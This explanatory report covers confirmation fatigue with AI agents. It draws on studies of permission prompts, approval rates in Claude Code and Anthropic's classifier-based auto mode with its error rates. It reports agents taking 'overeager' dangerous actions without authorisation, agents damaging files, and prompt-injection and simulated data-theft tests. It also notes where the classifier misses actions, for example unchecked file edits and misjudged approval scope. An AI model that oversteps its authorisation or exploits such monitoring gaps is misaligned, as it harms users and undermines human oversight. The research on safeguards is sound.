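When Vance and colleagues varied a warning's appearance by adding a symbol, a red background or a small movement, people's attention to it fell more slowly. People paid attention to the varied warnings and followed them 20% more of the time, according to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018). But a red background gives the user no new information, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't understand the command they are approving.

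A more encouraging study, *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued past 33% of warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

The warnings about dangerous sites were nearly always right, while identity warnings were often false alarms. Firefox also remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, but Chrome showed its warning every time. The study can't prove that these differences explain why users ignored some warnings more than others. Still, Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often, so it seems likely that users heed warnings that are rare and usually correct.

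### How people answer agents' requests

Claude Code users approve almost every request. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

A controlled study offers better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

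The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. The people who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the rates are very low for commands meant to look dangerous. If a user noticed only 5% of wrong flights, asking about the $420 booking would save an average of 42 cents, less than the assumed cost of the interruption.

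Many people stop answering confirmation requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that start with a user message) compared with 5% for new users. Some had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though they may also have been doing harder tasks that needed more correction.

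Other users remove the checks. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, the mode with no checks.

Developers describe their own attention as selective. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests:

- 48% said they read requests carefully;
- 34% skimmed them;
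- 21% approved them by default;
- 34% had become less careful over time;
- 77% looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group of 16 users, of whom only three read requests carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

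*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by agents. Over time, they approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments. They may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but that alone would not explain why they also seemed to check less.

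But fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on all 18 approved 40% of those seven. When a model handled some of the harmless actions and people answered only ten questions, they approved 46%.

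Asking fewer questions didn't make participants more careful, at least in a study that took about 11 minutes. Some of their approvals were reasonable. Of those asked about every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

### How inattention weakens confirmation

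How many errors confirmation prevents depends heavily on the user. Suppose an agent would make five serious errors in 100 tasks, and asks for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should. It then asks about 4.6 of the errors and makes the other 0.4 without asking. The table shows how many errors remain, and how many would remain if the agent always asked.

| Share of errors users catch when asked | Errors left at 92% recall | Errors left at 100% recall |
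|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| 13.6% | 4.37 | 4.32 |

This illustration combines two separate tests of Operator, one of its everyday errors and one of how often it asked for confirmation. The 13.6% catch rate comes from the study of coding commands, and the others are assumptions.

If users catch 30% of errors, raising recall to 100% prevents only 0.12 more errors in 100 tasks. Getting users to catch 70% instead would prevent 1.84 more. A developer who improves recall by adding many unnecessary questions could therefore end up with more errors than before.

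### Ways to ask less

Developers have several ways to reduce the number of questions or make each one more useful.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the damage an agent can do | Tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer |
| Undo | Makes a mistake cheaper | Protection for actions that nobody can reverse |
| Automatic approval | A model answers most requests | The user's own judgement, and some dangerous actions get through |
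| Grouped requests | One careful answer replaces several | Details that aren't known yet |
| Preview | Makes a problem easier to notice | Time, and some legitimate actions |
| Friction matched to risk | Saves the user's attention for serious actions | Protection when the system misjudges the risk |

#### Sandboxes and undo

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. The agent can work within these limits mostly without asking. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

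A sandbox also helps people who can't judge whether to approve a request. Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker using Cowork to understand a command that finds and deletes every temporary file, so Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user shares. A folder can be read-only, or Claude can have permission to change files in it but not delete them, though it could still damage a document by changing it.

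The disadvantage of a sandbox is that someone has to configure each new ability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. A sandbox would do little for the flight errand, because the airline, the colleague's inbox and the online calendar are all outside it.

Undo doesn't restrict the agent in this way. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit project files without a check, because programmers normally use version control, which keeps earlier versions. Undo could cover a large share of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions through its developer service appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask eight questions per 1,000 actions. But Claude itself classified the actions, and about half of them came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo.

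Users also have to see a change before they can undo it. OpenAI warns that when Codex changes something through a desktop app, the change may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app saves it to disk. And undo doesn't work for payments or for emails that someone has already read.

#### Automatic approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. It works in three steps:

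1. Claude Code allows actions it considers safe, such as reading files or editing them in the project.
2. A fast filter checks every other action and blocks anything doubtful.
3. A slower check reasons about the blocked actions and allows those that it considers harmless.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. This prevents Claude's explanations from leading it to a bad decision and makes the classifier harder for an attacker to influence. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

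Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are dangerous steps an agent took to help, without the user's authorisation. The slower check removes nearly all the needless blocks but misses more overeager actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

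In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a user's approval of one risky action as permission for a similar one later.

Later tests gave very different results. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 12% of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Auto mode seems good at stopping obviously dangerous commands and much worse when it's unclear what the user's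 request allows.

Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.8% of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in that mode, while none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without any checks, prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode explains little of the Claude models' result.

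#### Better questions

The remaining remedies keep the user involved. One is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a way to reduce fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger, but either way they must be reading plans more closely than permission requests.

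But the user approves a plan before details such as the fare are known. When Cloudscape Design System groups requests for several tools, it still shows the details of each, one tool at a time, and lets the user approve or skip it. The user is interrupted less often but still has to make a decision about every tool.

Previews are meant to improve each decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so an ordinary confirmation prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

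The researchers had 80 people approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
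| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence was uncertain. People also rejected legitimate requests more often as the information increased, and found the two most detailed designs much more demanding than the short description.

The rule for when to ask can also help decide when a full preview is worthwhile. People caught 45% of unsafe requests with the short description and 76% with the full preview. If they caught wrong flights at the same rates, the preview would save about $2.60 more than the short description on the $420 booking, but take 17 seconds longer to read. For the archived email, it would save less than a cent more.

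Matching friction to risk is meant to reduce confirmation fatigue. Cloudscape Design System uses lasting permissions for routine tools and a typed phrase for some irreversible actions. If an agent is about to delete several databases, the request lists them all instead. The weakness of this approach is that the system has to judge the risk correctly, which is hard when a button is labeled only "Continue".

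### More autonomy or more questions

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every agent action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says people need to be able to monitor an agent and step in when it matters. The studies of Claude Code support this for programming, where someone can stop a long job halfway and test the result. Stepping in is much less useful when an agent presses "Pay", because the action is over before anyone can react. Anthropic says people may be slower to move away from approvals in fields where an agent's work is harder to check.

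Autonomy also saves time. Anthropic reports that among Claude Code's business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests*, or proposed code changes. The most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it, so the mode itself might not account for the whole increase.

A stronger argument is that questions lose value as agents improve. If users notice only 13.6% of wrong flights, asking about the $420 booking is no longer worthwhile once the agent gets fewer than about one in 114 bookings wrong, instead of one in 670. But people who trust an agent more will probably give it more expensive tasks. For a $42,000 transfer, the error rate would have to be 100 times lower before the agent could stop asking. Attackers would also focus on whatever agents do without asking, so a low error rate in ordinary use might not last.

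The study with 1,053 testers suggests that asking the user to confirm everything would add very little to a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and users would still have had to answer every prompt. People might do better if they saw only the requests the classifier was unsure about, though Yan's participants weren't more careful when they had fewer questions to answer.

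The best reason to keep some questions is that a classifier lacks facts only the user knows, such as whether they would pay $30 more to avoid leaving at 5 a.m. Requiring approval also gives users control over their own money, which they may want even if the agent never makes mistakes. The rule for when to ask omits the value of that control because it includes only the losses that a question prevents.

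People seem to want this control. Yan let one group of participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. But they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent then asked about, and stopped fewer of these actions overall than the people who had to approve everything.

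On balance, the evidence supports dropping questions about frequent, low-stakes, reversible actions and about most shell commands. The case for dropping questions about payments and messages is much weaker. These actions are less frequent, so asking about them causes less fatigue, and "Pay $420 to this airline?" is far easier to understand than a shell command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

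In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code. They are good evidence about dangerous commands but much weaker evidence about everyday emails and bookings.
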